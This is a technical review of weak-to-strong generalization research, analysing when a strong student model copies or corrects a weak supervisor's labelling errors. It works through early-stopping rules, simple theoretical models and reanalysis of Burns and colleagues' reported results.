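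A single similarity score can't determine how much error a student will inherit, however. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a two-dimensional example with two groups of supervisors. Both groups have an average squared error of 5, and their errors have the same spread of sizes across directions. If the largest error lies in a direction that the student can represent, the student inherits it and has an error of 6. Otherwise, training filters it out and the student's error is 3. This is a mathematical model with a very simple student, but like the probe experiment, it shows that how easily an error is copied depends on the student as well as the supervisor.

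### Larger students copy less but can lose more

For a given supervisor, larger students copy fewer errors by the end of training, even though they have more capacity to fit the supervisor's quirks. Burns and colleagues saw agreement fall with student size on all three kinds of task, and on the language benchmarks the trend also appeared when they measured loss instead of counting matching answers. They connect this with earlier work on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), where researchers found it surprisingly hard to get a close match even when the student had ample capacity.

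The study describes these students as trained without early stopping, although the language-benchmark runs did stop early. This discrepancy probably doesn't explain the trend, because the trend also appeared in the chess and reward-modelling runs.

Much larger students can still lose the most accuracy after an early peak, because they have more corrections to lose. In an invented example where the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the smaller student's agreement with correct labels rises from 0.90 to 0.96, while the larger student's stays at 0.96.

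| | a_w early | a_w at the end | Accuracy early | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student slightly larger than the supervisor | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.705 | 0.741 |
| Student much larger than the supervisor | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.882 | 0.807 |

The larger student copies fewer errors than the smaller one at the end of training, so a plot of final agreement against student size slopes downwards. The larger student has also lost 7.5 points of accuracy since its early checkpoint, which the plot doesn't show, while the smaller student has only improved.

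The published figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Without step-by-step curves, we can't tell whether larger students settle at a lower level of copying or are heading for the same level as smaller students and have further to go when training ends.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) offers some support for the less comforting explanation. In its experiments, a student larger than its teacher did better than the teacher only when distillation data was limited. With enough data, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's, because the larger model can represent everything the smaller one does and eventually learns to do the same. But those runs used between 8 and 512 billion tokens (word fragments), whereas the chess students in the original study had 50,000 puzzles. The result therefore applies to students trained on very large amounts of data and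 does not predict how well a student will do after a short fine-tuning run.

In chess, larger students agreed less with a given supervisor, but their PGR also fell. Some of their disagreements may have been new bad moves, and the larger students also had a wider gap to recover.

The downward trend could also reverse at larger sizes. A November 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum compares the student to an emulator, a program that runs old video games on a modern computer. To emulate an old console faithfully, the computer must be much more powerful than the console. Similarly, a student somewhat stronger than its supervisor may be unable to reproduce its errors, while a vastly stronger one could. The post also argues that copying becomes easier if the student's pretraining data include text from models like the supervisor. Newer models were probably trained on a good deal of such text, so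 the size trend from 2023 should be measured again before anyone relies on it.

### How predictable human errors are

The size trend is reassuring only if human supervisors are as hard to imitate as small language models. Burns and colleagues doubt this, since a future model trained on human writing might answer as a human rater would instead of giving its own best answer. Christiano and colleagues had called this failure the "human simulator" in earlier theoretical work. Burns and colleagues suggest having people with about a third-grade education supervise strong models, to test whether the results resemble those from weak model supervisors.

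People also make mistakes that nobody could predict, because they are tired or click the wrong button. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that asking a noisy human enough times can average out random errors, but when a human is systematically wrong, one has to ask different questions. Researchers can measure how much human error is random and how much is systematic, and image labelling provides the best data.

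*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) had three paid workers label each of 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as deer, horse and truck. A single worker's labels were wrong 17–18% of the time, and a majority vote cut this to 9%. Voting therefore removed about half the error, which supports the reply. But if the workers had erred independently and at the same rate on every image, at least two of the three would have been wrong on about 8.3% of images, and the vote's error rate could not have been higher than that. The actual 9% is slightly higher, so the workers must have shared some mistakes.

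Those shared mistakes seem to do more harm than their number would suggest. The researchers made synthetic labels that confused each pair of classes as often as the workers did, but chose the mislabeled images at random. A standard network scored 85% after training on one set of human labels, and six points higher after training on the matching synthetic set. Some training methods designed for noisy labels narrowed the gap, and a few removed it.

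Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, found a likely reason. They trained 1,500 networks on these human labels, leaving out a different random portion of selected images each time. For some wrongly labelled images, most networks predicted the workers' wrong label even when that image was missing from their training data, so they had learned a pattern in the errors. Many of these images formed tight clusters, such as a group of deer that workers tended to call horses. By contrast, networks often failed to learn the synthetic errors at all.

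Language models can also learn human error patterns, at least in education, where developers want simulated pupils who make realistic mistakes. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) trained a simulator that reproduced 31.5% of real learners' errors in one set of dialogues and 56.5% in another. An error counted as reproduced only if it matched on all three labels describing its structure. The next-best method reached about a fifth of the higher figure, so far more errors were predictable than weaker simulators' results had indicated. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) needed no examples of human errors. Its training procedure links wrong answers to the misconceptions that could produce them, and its models' wrong answers matched those that experts had written for multiple-choice questions with 65% higher precision than before.

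Without such training, models imitate mistakes less convincingly. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), a small language model told to hold a misconception tended to switch to the correct answer after feedback, whether or not the feedback addressed that misconception. Weak-to-strong training is meant to exploit this tendency towards the right answer. But fine-tuning made the model better at keeping its misconception until it received feedback that addressed it, and the improvement carried over to another data set. Fine-tuning on a human supervisor's labels also rewards a model for reproducing errors, although this is unintended.

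None of these tasks closely resembles supervising a model more capable than its raters. People paid a few cents to sort blurry photographs tend to make careless mistakes, which voting and a good student can each remove. On questions beyond the raters' competence, more of the errors are likely to come from shared misconceptions or bias. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, warns that the biases of human evaluators can produce systematic errors in this kind of oversight. A student with such supervisors would be like the probe trained on mixed errors. It could correct the careless mistakes and achieve a good PGR while still copying the mistakes its raters share.

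## Why correction can come first and be lost later

Every training step moves the student towards its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. Correction can still come first if the student learns the correct part of those labels faster than the mistaken part. A two-part linear model that can be solved by hand behaves this way. Published theory covers more realistic models, including some in which the student keeps its corrections however long it trains.

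### Two directions learned at different speeds

A linear model's predictions are a sum of independent patterns, or directions, each with a coefficient. The true labels have one set of coefficients and the weak labels have another. The student starts with every coefficient at zero. Suppose it trains by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on unlimited data. Its coefficient c_i in direction i then approaches the weak label's coefficient w_i at a speed λ_i:

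dc_i/dt = λ_i (w_i − c_i), which gives c_i(t) = (1 − e^(−λ_i t)) w_i

The speed is higher along directions in which the student's internal features vary more. The true labels don't appear in the equation. They are used only to compute the risk, which is the squared difference between the student's coefficients and the true ones, summed over directions.

Take a signal direction and an error direction. In the signal direction, the true coefficient is 1, the supervisor has it right, and the student learns at speed 1. In the error direction, the true coefficient is 0, the supervisor has 0.8, and the student learns at speed 0.1. The supervisor's risk is 0.8², or 0.64. The student's risk is

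risk(t) = e^(−2t) + 0.64(1 − e^(−0.1t))²

The first term is the signal that the student has not yet learned, and the second is the error that it has already copied. The student's loss on the weak labels is e^(−2t) + 0.64e^(−0.2t), which always decreases as t increases.

| Time | Signal coefficient | Error coefficient | Risk | Loss on weak labels | Agreement on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
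| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.640 | – |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.141 | 0.659 | 0.18 |
| 2.3 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.037 | 0.414 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.099 | 0.235 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.256 | 0.087 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.478 | 0.012 | 0.90 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.640 | 0 | 1.00 |

Risk reaches its minimum of about 0.037 near t = 2.3, when the student has learned 90% of the signal and 21% of the error. It then rises to the supervisor's 0.64. At the minimum, a quarter of the original loss on weak labels remains, and nearly all of it is error that the student has not copied.

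The last column treats the models as classifiers. It assumes that the two directions are independent, normally distributed inputs and that each model outputs the sign of its weighted sum. A model whose error coefficient is r times its signal coefficient then misclassifies a fraction arctan(r)/π of inputs. The supervisor, with r = 0.8, is right 79% of the time. The student's r is always smaller, so it errs only where the supervisor does, and it agrees with a fraction arctan(r)/arctan(0.8) of the supervisor's wrong labels. The student is right 94% of the time at t = 2.3 and 85% at t = 10.

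The classifier version also shows that the model explains how a student loses its corrections better than how it comes to make them. Since r only grows, accuracy in the model is highest immediately after training begins. Real students often improve first, so that improvement must come from something the model leaves out, such as randomly initialised output weights that training has to override.

A student that starts with some of the signal should stop sooner. If its signal coefficient is 0.9 before training, the lowest risk comes at about t = 0.56 instead of 2.3. This would fit the early peaks that Burns and colleagues saw for the much larger students in their reward-modelling runs.

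### When stopping early gains little

Now swap the speeds, so that the student learns the error at speed 1 and the signal at speed 0.1. Its risk becomes

risk(t) = e^(−0.2t) + 0.64(1 − e^(−t))²

Subtracting the supervisor's 0.64 and factoring gives

risk(t) − 0.64 = e^(−0.2t) × [1 − 1.28e^(−0.8t) + 0.64e^(−1.8t)]

The bracket never drops below 0.35, so the student's risk is above the supervisor's at every stopping time. It peaks at about 1.15 near t = 2.2 and then approaches 0.64 from above. As a classifier, this student repeats all of the supervisor's mistakes and adds some of its own. Errors tied to an obvious feature, such as the flipped labels on the longest prompts, can have this effect.

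If the two speeds are equal, the student is a scaled-down copy of its supervisor throughout training. Stopping at 61% of full size lowers the risk from 0.64 to 0.39. But scaling doesn't change the sign of any answer, so accuracy and agreement on wrong labels stay the same. Squared error can therefore improve without the student correcting any wrong labels.

A well-known negative result comes from a setting much like this one. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, assume that inputs vary equally in every direction, so training can't favour signal over error. They treat the pretrained student as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas, and the task is to bring out one of them. The supervisor's labels point to the right concept but distort it. Plain fine-tuning yields a compromise between the weak labels and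 the original student, with a number η for how strongly the student is held to its starting point. A large η represents training for few epochs or changing few weights. If B_w is the supervisor's squared bias and B_s the untrained student's, then

expected risk ≥ (1/(1 + η))² B_w + (η/(1 + η))² B_s + a further term that is never negative

When both models are biased, no choice of η brings the bound to zero, but the bound can drop below both biases. For example, its lowest value is 0.28 when B_w = 0.64, B_s = 0.5 and the further term is zero. The proposition therefore rules out full recovery through this kind of early stopping, but it allows the student to outperform its supervisor.

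The result was worse in their language-model example, where they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on answers that a much weaker model, Falcon 7B, had written in the voice of a pirate. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the fine-tuned model replied like a pirate and gave no rhymes, although the original model answered easily. As an alternative, Somerstep and colleagues put a few weak answers in the prompt and had the strong model write new training answers, which do less damage when copied because they are better. For example, the strong model adopted the pirate voice but named the right actor in a film where Falcon had named the wrong one.

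### What sets the speeds

The two-direction model assumes the speeds. Random feature networks offer a reason why the student would learn the error slowly. These two-layer networks have a fixed, random first layer, so training changes only the output weights. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* follows a set-up from Medvedev and colleagues in which supervisor and student differ only in width. The supervisor has a limited number of units and is trained on true labels as well as its width allows. The student is infinitely wide, has unlimited weak labels and trains by gradient flow.

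Such a student learns coarse patterns before fine ones. A narrow supervisor can represent coarse patterns well, and its errors are mostly in finer patterns near the limit of what its width allows, which the student learns later. The student's error therefore has one part that falls as it learns the task and another that rises as it copies the supervisor's mistakes. If training continues indefinitely, the sum of the two approaches the supervisor's error.

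If the target's patterns are all equally fine and training stops at the right time, the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's. Ignoring constants, a supervisor with an error of 0.01 could train a student with an error of 0.0001. No stopping time can do better than the square, a limit Medvedev and colleagues had already established.

The theory also gives the length of the safe period. Let the inputs have d dimensions, let k measure how fine the target's patterns are, and let the supervisor have d^α units, with α greater than k. Up to constants and logarithms, the student learns the target by time d^(k+1) and has copied the supervisor's error by about d^(α+1). With d = 100, k = 2 and α = 3, the second time is 100 times the first. With that much room, an experimenter could stop far from the best point and still have a student much better than its supervisor, though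 the gain shrinks as training nears the second time.

Targets that mix coarse and fine patterns are harder. Suppose most of the target has fineness 2 and a small part has fineness 4. The outcome depends on whether the supervisor can represent the fine part:

| Supervisor's width | Supervisor's error | Best student's error | What limits the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| d³ | About 1/d | About 1/d | The supervisor can't represent the fine part, so its labels barely contain it |
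| d⁵ | About 1/d³ | About 1/d⁵ | By the time the student learns the fine part, it is also copying errors of the same fineness |

The size of the fine part differs between the rows, so they are separate examples and don't compare widths on one task. In the second row, the square of the supervisor's error would be 1/d⁶. The student falls short of that because no single stopping time suits both parts. In a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions, the checkpoint that best preserves corrections on the easy questions could likewise come too early for the hard ones.

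These results concern formulas that approximate very wide networks in many dimensions. For ReLU networks, they assume without proof that the approximation is accurate, though simulations match it closely. The first row of the table also assumes that the student has no prior training. A pretrained language model may already represent some of the fine part, and the labels would then only need to elicit it.

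Yao and colleagues include such a head start in their theory. In their model, a randomly initialised student fails to learn a hard task even from true labels, because the few examples per dimension can't lift it out of the noise. For a pretrained student, write r for the distance from the correct direction, μ for the strength with which true labels would pull it in, and φ for the largest disturbance that the supervisor's bias can cause. Their theorem bounds the pull towards the truth from below:

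pull ≥ μr² − φr

The bound is positive as long as r is greater than φ/μ. Training therefore brings the student closer to the truth until it is within about φ/μ, after which the theorem no longer guarantees progress. A more biased supervisor raises φ, so improvement ends further from the truth. The proof covers only students that start close to the correct direction, with a limit of 0.6 to 6.1 degrees depending on the activation function, but in simulations students succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees.

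### How a student can unlearn a correct pattern

In the linear model, the student keeps the signal and adds error to it, but the small image networks of Oh and colleagues can lose the signal itself. Their supervisor can use only easy signals, so it correctly labels inputs that contain both easy and hard signals and guesses on inputs that contain only hard ones. Oh and colleagues prove that when weak labels are plentiful, the student at some early stopping time predicts the true label for every training example, including those the supervisor mislabelled, and for almost every new input.

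Their proof covers training only up to this stopping time. They observed the later decline in experiments and explain it informally by the logistic loss they used. Under this loss, each example changes the student's weights in proportion to the probability that the student gives to the class opposite the label. Once the student is confident and correct, correctly labelled examples have almost no effect, while mislabelled ones have nearly their maximum effect.

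A simplified count shows how this can reverse learning. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 examples have both easy and hard signals and are all labelled correctly. Another 300 have only hard signals, and half of them are mislabelled. The remaining 400 have only easy signals and don't affect what the student learns about hard signals.

| Stage | Push towards the hard signal | Push away from it |
|---|---|---|
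| Start, with the student at 50% on everything | 300 × 0.5 + 150 × 0.5 = 225 | 150 × 0.5 = 75 |
| Later, at 99% on inputs with both signals and 90% on hard-only inputs | 300 × 0.01 + 150 × 0.1 = 18 | 150 × 0.9 = 135 |

The labels are the same at both stages, but once the student gets the examples that taught it the hard signal right, those examples have little further effect on training. This differs from learning an error that was slow to learn from the start, and it suggests a different remedy. A loss that kept some weight on examples the student already gets right might slow the reversal, though Oh and colleagues did not test one.

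With few weak labels, the student in this model can train until it fits every label, and the stopping time matters much less. The result instead depends on the quantity

n p² s⁴ / (σ⁴ d)

where n is the number of weak labels, p the share of inputs with both kinds of signal, s the strength of the hard signal, σ the strength of the noise and d the number of dimensions. Above one constant, fitting the wrong labels is harmless, which is called benign overfitting. Below another constant, its error stays above 12% of the share of hard-only inputs. The supervisor's error is about 50% of that share, so the theorem for this harmful case doesn't by itself show that the student fails to improve.

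In the simulations, with the settings Oh and colleagues used, the quantity is about 0.5 for 75 weak labels and 13.5 for 2,000. The student with 75 labels ended close to its supervisor's 85% accuracy, and the student with 2,000 ended above it. The early peak and later decline appeared with 20,000 labels.

They looked for the same pattern in pairs of handwritten digits, some of them dimmed to 2% of normal brightness to serve as hard signals. Every student trained for 300 epochs:

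| Weak labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The gain rises and then shrinks, as the theory predicts. But this is weak support, because each row has only five runs and the standard deviation of the students' accuracy between runs was 1.2 to 4.0 points.

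### Correction that survives full training

A student also keeps its corrections if it can't represent the supervisor's errors at all. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for tasks with numerical answers, scored by squared error. They define the misfit as the trained student's remaining error on the weak labels and show that

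student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

In the proof, the functions the student could learn are points in a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two members is also a member. The set contains the true function but may not contain the supervisor. A fully trained student is the member closest to the supervisor. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is therefore at least the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth. If the student can only approximate the truth, or sees only a finite number of weak labels, the inequality holds up to an added error term.

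In the two-direction example, a student without the error direction finishes with a misfit of 0.64 and a risk of zero, and training it longer does not undo its correction. A student with both directions finishes with no misfit and no gain.

The theorem doesn't apply to a student that stops early, because such a student is not yet the closest member of its set. At t = 1 in the two-direction example, the student's misfit is 0.659, but it has improved on its supervisor by only 0.499. A large loss on weak labels can mean that the student is not reproducing their errors or that it hasn't learned the task yet. The convexity assumption holds when training changes only a linear output layer, but it fits less well when fine-tuning a whole language model, which also changes the model's internal features.

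A student that could represent some of the errors may still not copy them if doing so makes it wrong on other inputs. Lang and colleagues base their theory on neighbouring inputs, such as paraphrases of the same film review. If a mislabelled review has many correctly labelled paraphrases, a student that gives paraphrases the same answer can't copy the mistake without disagreeing with all those correct labels, so copying it would increase the training loss.

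Their measure of this effect, called expansion, is roughly how well sets of correctly labelled inputs connect to the mislabelled ones. Call it c, let α be the supervisor's error rate within one class, and let D be the student's rate of disagreement with the weak labels. For a student that always answers neighbours alike, and subject to limits on D and on the size of the sets, the theorem gives

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c)

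With α = 0.3, c = 0.9 and D = 0.3, the student's error is at most 19.5%, compared with the supervisor's 30%. The bound depends only on the resulting student, not on how long training lasted.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews with a crude supervisor, a rule that counts the words "incredible" and "horrible". The student was a linear classifier on fixed sentence representations. The student's errors below are the worst of five runs.

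| True class | Expansion | Supervisor's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The theory separated the class where correction occurred from the class where it didn't. But its expansion condition provably fails whenever the student can fit the supervisor's labels exactly. A large language model may well be able to do that when all its weights are trained, and the theorem would then not apply.

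Benign overfitting can protect a student that fits every weak label. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a linear student that has far more features than training examples and uses the smallest weights that fit all the weak labels. All the examples reinforce the true direction, while the student fits each wrong label through tiny adjustments spread over a huge number of other directions. These adjustments mostly cancel on a new input.

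The student's accuracy depends on how much of the true direction survives compared with the contamination from everything else:

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(survival / contamination)/π

A ratio of 0.1 gives 53% accuracy and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. Wu and Sahai prove that as the problem grows, a supervisor barely better than chance can train a student whose accuracy approaches 100%, provided there are enough weak labels. The student could have represented the supervisor exactly, so limited capacity doesn't explain the correction. The student reproduces every wrong label on its training inputs but almost none of the supervisor's errors on new inputs.

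Wu and Sahai also expect an upper limit on the number of weak labels, because the student should imitate its supervisor once labels far outnumber features. This could happen with fewer labels if the supervisor's mistaken direction is moderately prominent among the student's own features. In simulations with supervisors trained on 50 labelled examples, the student's accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels instead of jumping to 100%.

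In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) remove even the student's advantage in features. Supervisor and student are the same kind of linear model, and both train to convergence without a weight penalty. The supervisor learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns from m of the supervisor's predictions. When m is smaller than the number of dimensions, the student can reproduce the supervisor only within an m-dimensional subspace. The student outperforms the supervisor if that subspace keeps more signal than noise.

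With too few weak labels, the student misses the signal, and with too many, it learns the supervisor's noise. Depending on the noise and on how quickly feature strength declines, the student can outperform the supervisor at every number of weak labels, m, below the number of dimensions, in one interval, or in two intervals separated by a range where it does worse. When the student has more features than the supervisor, its width can become the limiting factor instead of m, and then more weak labels help. Zeinalpour and Najafi connect the harm from too many weak labels with *Distillation Scaling Laws*, in which large students also lost their advantage when distillation data became abundant.

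A ridge penalty, which penalizes large weights, is another substitute for stopping early. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* derives cases where a student trained with this penalty beats its supervisor and also improves faster with scale. In the two-direction example, a penalty of strength κ multiplies each coefficient by λ_i/(λ_i + κ) after full training. The best strength, about 0.27, lowers the risk to 0.092, compared with 0.64 for the supervisor and 0.037 for the best stopping time. Early stopping does better than the penalty because it separates fast directions from slow ones more sharply.

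### When the stopping time matters

Stopping time is decisive when the student can represent the supervisor's errors, has enough weak labels to learn them, and learns them more slowly than the task. It matters little in the other cases, for different reasons:

| Condition | Effect of the stopping time | What determines the result instead |
|---|---|---|
| The student learns the errors much faster than the task | No stopping time beats the supervisor | The supervisor or the student's features |
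| The student can't represent the errors | Any time after the student has learned the task will do | The misfit |
| Copying errors forces mistakes on similar inputs | Small while the student treats similar inputs alike | Expansion |
| Few weak labels compared with features | Full training can be safe | The number of weak labels |
| A suitable penalty on the weights | Full training can be safe | The strength of the penalty |

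The approaches in the last two rows still allow ground-truth leakage if true labels are used to choose the number of weak labels or the strength of the penalty.

Fine-tuned language models probably belong in more than one row. The single-epoch decline in reward modelling suggests that the students could represent the errors and learned them late, while randomly flipped labels behave more like errors that a student can't represent. Tasks with only a few thousand weak labels may be closer to benign overfitting. The loss on weak labels falls in all these cases, so a trainer who sees only that loss can't tell which one applies.

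## What stopping on true labels adds to the reported result

A training run produces many checkpoints, and a study usually reports the score of one. Burns and colleagues compared three ways of choosing it: taking the last checkpoint, the one that agrees best with held-out weak labels, or the one that scores best on true labels. On their language benchmarks, the choice of method changed the median PGR by as much as 15 percentage points.

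### Three rules for keeping a checkpoint

The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of epochs in advance and keep the last checkpoint. This needs no validation labels, so true labels can influence the result only if the experimenter used them to pick the number of epochs.

For weak-label stopping, the experimenter keeps some of the inputs labeled by the supervisor out of the student's training data. At regular intervals during training, the experimenter counts how many of the student's answers on these inputs match the supervisor's labels. The checkpoint with the most matches is kept.

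True-label stopping works the same way, except that the experimenter counts correct answers. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" and use it to estimate how much an ideal stopping rule could add.

In this invented run, the supervisor's accuracy is 0.70 and the ceiling is 0.90:

| Step | Agreement on correct labels | Agreement on wrong labels | Overall agreement | Accuracy | PGR | Rule that keeps it |
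|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.765 | 0.795 | 0.475 | None |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.575 | True-label stopping |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.862 | 0.796 | 0.480 | Weak-label stopping |
| 600 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.858 | 0.786 | 0.430 | Training to the end |

Early stopping on weak labels gains five PGR points over the last checkpoint but ends almost ten points below the best one. I chose these numbers to resemble the differences that Burns and colleagues measured on language tasks.

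A validation score can be used to rank the checkpoints after a full run, or to end the run once the score stops improving. In the second case, a temporary dip may end training before the student reaches its best checkpoint. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of ordinary training with correct labels, tests the two uses separately. It also compares choosing checkpoints by loss with choosing them by a target measure such as accuracy.

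That comparison matters for soft weak labels too. Suppose the supervisor gives the right class a probability of 60% and the student gives it 95%. The two models agree on the answer, but the student would have a lower loss on the weak label if it were less confident. Choosing by agreement therefore avoids a problem with choosing by loss, which can penalize a student for being confident and right.

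### What weak labels can detect

Weak-label stopping works when the student's problem is that it memorizes individual training examples. If memorizing many of them disrupts its answers on held-out inputs, the student will start to disagree with correct labels there. Its agreement with the weak labels then falls, so the rule picks an earlier checkpoint.

Stopping training where the student agrees most with its supervisor on validation data fails when the student learns a general pattern in the supervisor's errors, because each newly copied error raises agreement and lowers accuracy. A larger validation set doesn't fix this, because measuring agreement more precisely makes the rule more reliable at finding the student that best imitates its supervisor.

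Memorizing individual examples may also do little harm in large networks. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained image classifiers on 5,600 correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs and 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. They tracked accuracy on new pictures of cats and dogs while the networks learned the car labels. Small or shallow networks eventually got worse. Larger, deeper ones did best after they had fitted every random label, and stopping earlier brought no visible benefit. The pattern was similar when the random labels were on pictures of cats and dogs.

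Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also analysed a simpler, exactly solvable model. One part of it learns the rule shared by all the examples, and another part can fit individual random labels. The relative strength of the two parts determines whether the best time to stop is before the model has fitted every label. At one balance, fitting every label gives a lower error than stopping at any earlier point. The theory doesn't explain how a deep network would reach such a balance, and the experiments used image networks, not pretrained language models. But if large students behave similarly, weak-label stopping mainly keeps them from fitting random labels, which does little harm, and does nothing about the error patterns they learn.

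Theory is of little help in finding the right time to stop without true labels. Oh and colleagues prove that a good stopping time exists when weak labels are plentiful, and they estimate it. But the estimate depends on how strong and how common certain signals are in the data, which a trainer would not normally know.

### The measured differences

Burns and colleagues report these gains from true-label stopping, in percentage points of PGR:

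| Task | Gain over the end of training | Gain over weak-label stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | About 5 | Not reported |
| Language benchmarks | About 15 | About 10 |

On the language benchmarks, stopping on weak labels gained about five points over the last checkpoint, a third of what stopping on true labels gained. The other two-thirds depended on true labels, which the supervisor didn't have.

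The five-point gain in reward modelling matters because plain fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, so stopping on true labels would raise a typical result by about half. The five points are a median over all pairs of supervisor and student, including those close in size, which had little to gain from stopping early. The gain was probably larger for pairs further apart in size.

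These numbers come from 2023 models, and no later study appears to have repeated the three-way comparison on newer ones. Later papers tend to use one rule throughout. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for instance, trained for two epochs with OpenAI's default settings. Using one rule makes methods within a paper easier to compare, but readers can't tell whether a new method corrects more errors at its best or just loses fewer corrections by the end of training. Reporting results under all three rules would show which, with little extra work, because the experimenter already has true labels for scoring.

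### Which rule produced the headline results

Most of the well-known results from the original study do not use true-label stopping:

| Result of Burns and colleagues | PGR | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, plain fine-tuning | Above 20% even across very wide gaps, and often above 50% for the largest students | Weak-label |
| Language tasks, smallest supervisor and largest student, with confidence loss | Nearly 80%, compared with about 25% for plain fine-tuning | Weak-label |
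| Chess, plain fine-tuning | Near zero for the weakest supervisors, and above 40% for some narrow gaps | None, five epochs |
| Reward modelling, plain fine-tuning | About 10% | None, one epoch |
| Reward modelling, with generative fine-tuning and true-label stopping | About 30–40% | True-label |

Generative fine-tuning is an extra training stage before the student is trained on weak labels. It trains the student to predict the text of conversations and candidate replies, without labels showing which replies people preferred. Burns and colleagues also applied this stage to the ceiling model, and PGR still rose by about 10–20 points.

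The paper says that 30–40% would make reward modelling competitive with the language and chess results. That comparison is uneven because the language results used weak-label stopping and the chess results used no early stopping. Adding the 10–20 points from generative fine-tuning to the usual 10% gives roughly 20–30% for reward modelling without true-label stopping. The paper presents the 30–40% figure as an illustration of what ideal stopping could achieve, so the problem arises mainly when someone quotes it without that qualification.

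The chess results, by contrast, come from the last checkpoint, and we don't know how much higher the best checkpoints would have scored.

### How the confidence loss changes the comparison

The confidence loss trains the student partly on the weak label and partly on its own current answer:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability for one of the two classes, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for comparing predicted probabilities with a target. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's own answer, which is 1 if its probability is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α determines how much that answer counts. Burns and colleagues raised α steadily over the first fifth of training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They set t separately for each batch so that half the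 examples counted as 1, because the classes were balanced.

The formula amounts to training on a blended label, (1 − α)f_w(x) + αf̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor gives the wrong class a probability of 0.70 and the student gives it 0.20, which is below the threshold, so f̂_t(x) is 0. In plain fine-tuning the target is 0.70, and training pushes the student towards the error. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.70, or 0.175, and training pushes the student slightly further from the error. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.35, which makes the student less confident but keeps its probability for the wrong class below one half.

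In this example, the blended target stays above one half until α reaches about 0.29, which happens about 8% of the way through training for the largest students. The student has to keep its correction until then. Once α is high enough, including the student's current answer in the target helps preserve that answer.

The loss protects the student's answer when it disagrees with the supervisor's, whether or not the student is right. This is a reasonable risk when the student is much stronger than its supervisor, but a poor one when the two are close. Consistent with this, Burns and colleagues found that the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students and far better when the gap between student and supervisor was wide. It lowered agreement with the supervisor mainly on examples the supervisor got wrong.

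The confidence loss made true labels less useful for early stopping. When the gap between the weak and strong models was wide, stopping on true labels beat stopping on weak labels by 15 PGR points with plain fine-tuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

The confidence loss seems to do more than make up for a badly chosen checkpoint in the baseline. Under weak-label stopping, it improved the most extreme pair from about 25% to nearly 80%, a difference of about 55 points. If true-label stopping added 15 points to plain fine-tuning and 5 to the confidence loss, the difference would still be about 45, so plain fine-tuning would remain far behind even with ideal stopping. This estimate is rough because the 15 and 5 describe wide gaps in general, not this pair.

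Later tests found smaller gains. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) set α to 0.2 because its batches were small and the student's own answers could make training unstable. The confidence loss improved the strong student slightly. A low α limits the method's effect. In the example above, an α of 0.2 gives a target of 0.56, so the student would still learn the supervisor's wrong answer.

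### Luck in picking the best of many scores

Part of the gain from true-label stopping may be due to chance. A checkpoint's measured accuracy depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test set, so the highest score among many checkpoints is likely to be inflated by luck. Burns and colleagues chose the best step using the same test labels they used to score it, and they note that their best accuracies may be slightly too high for this reason.

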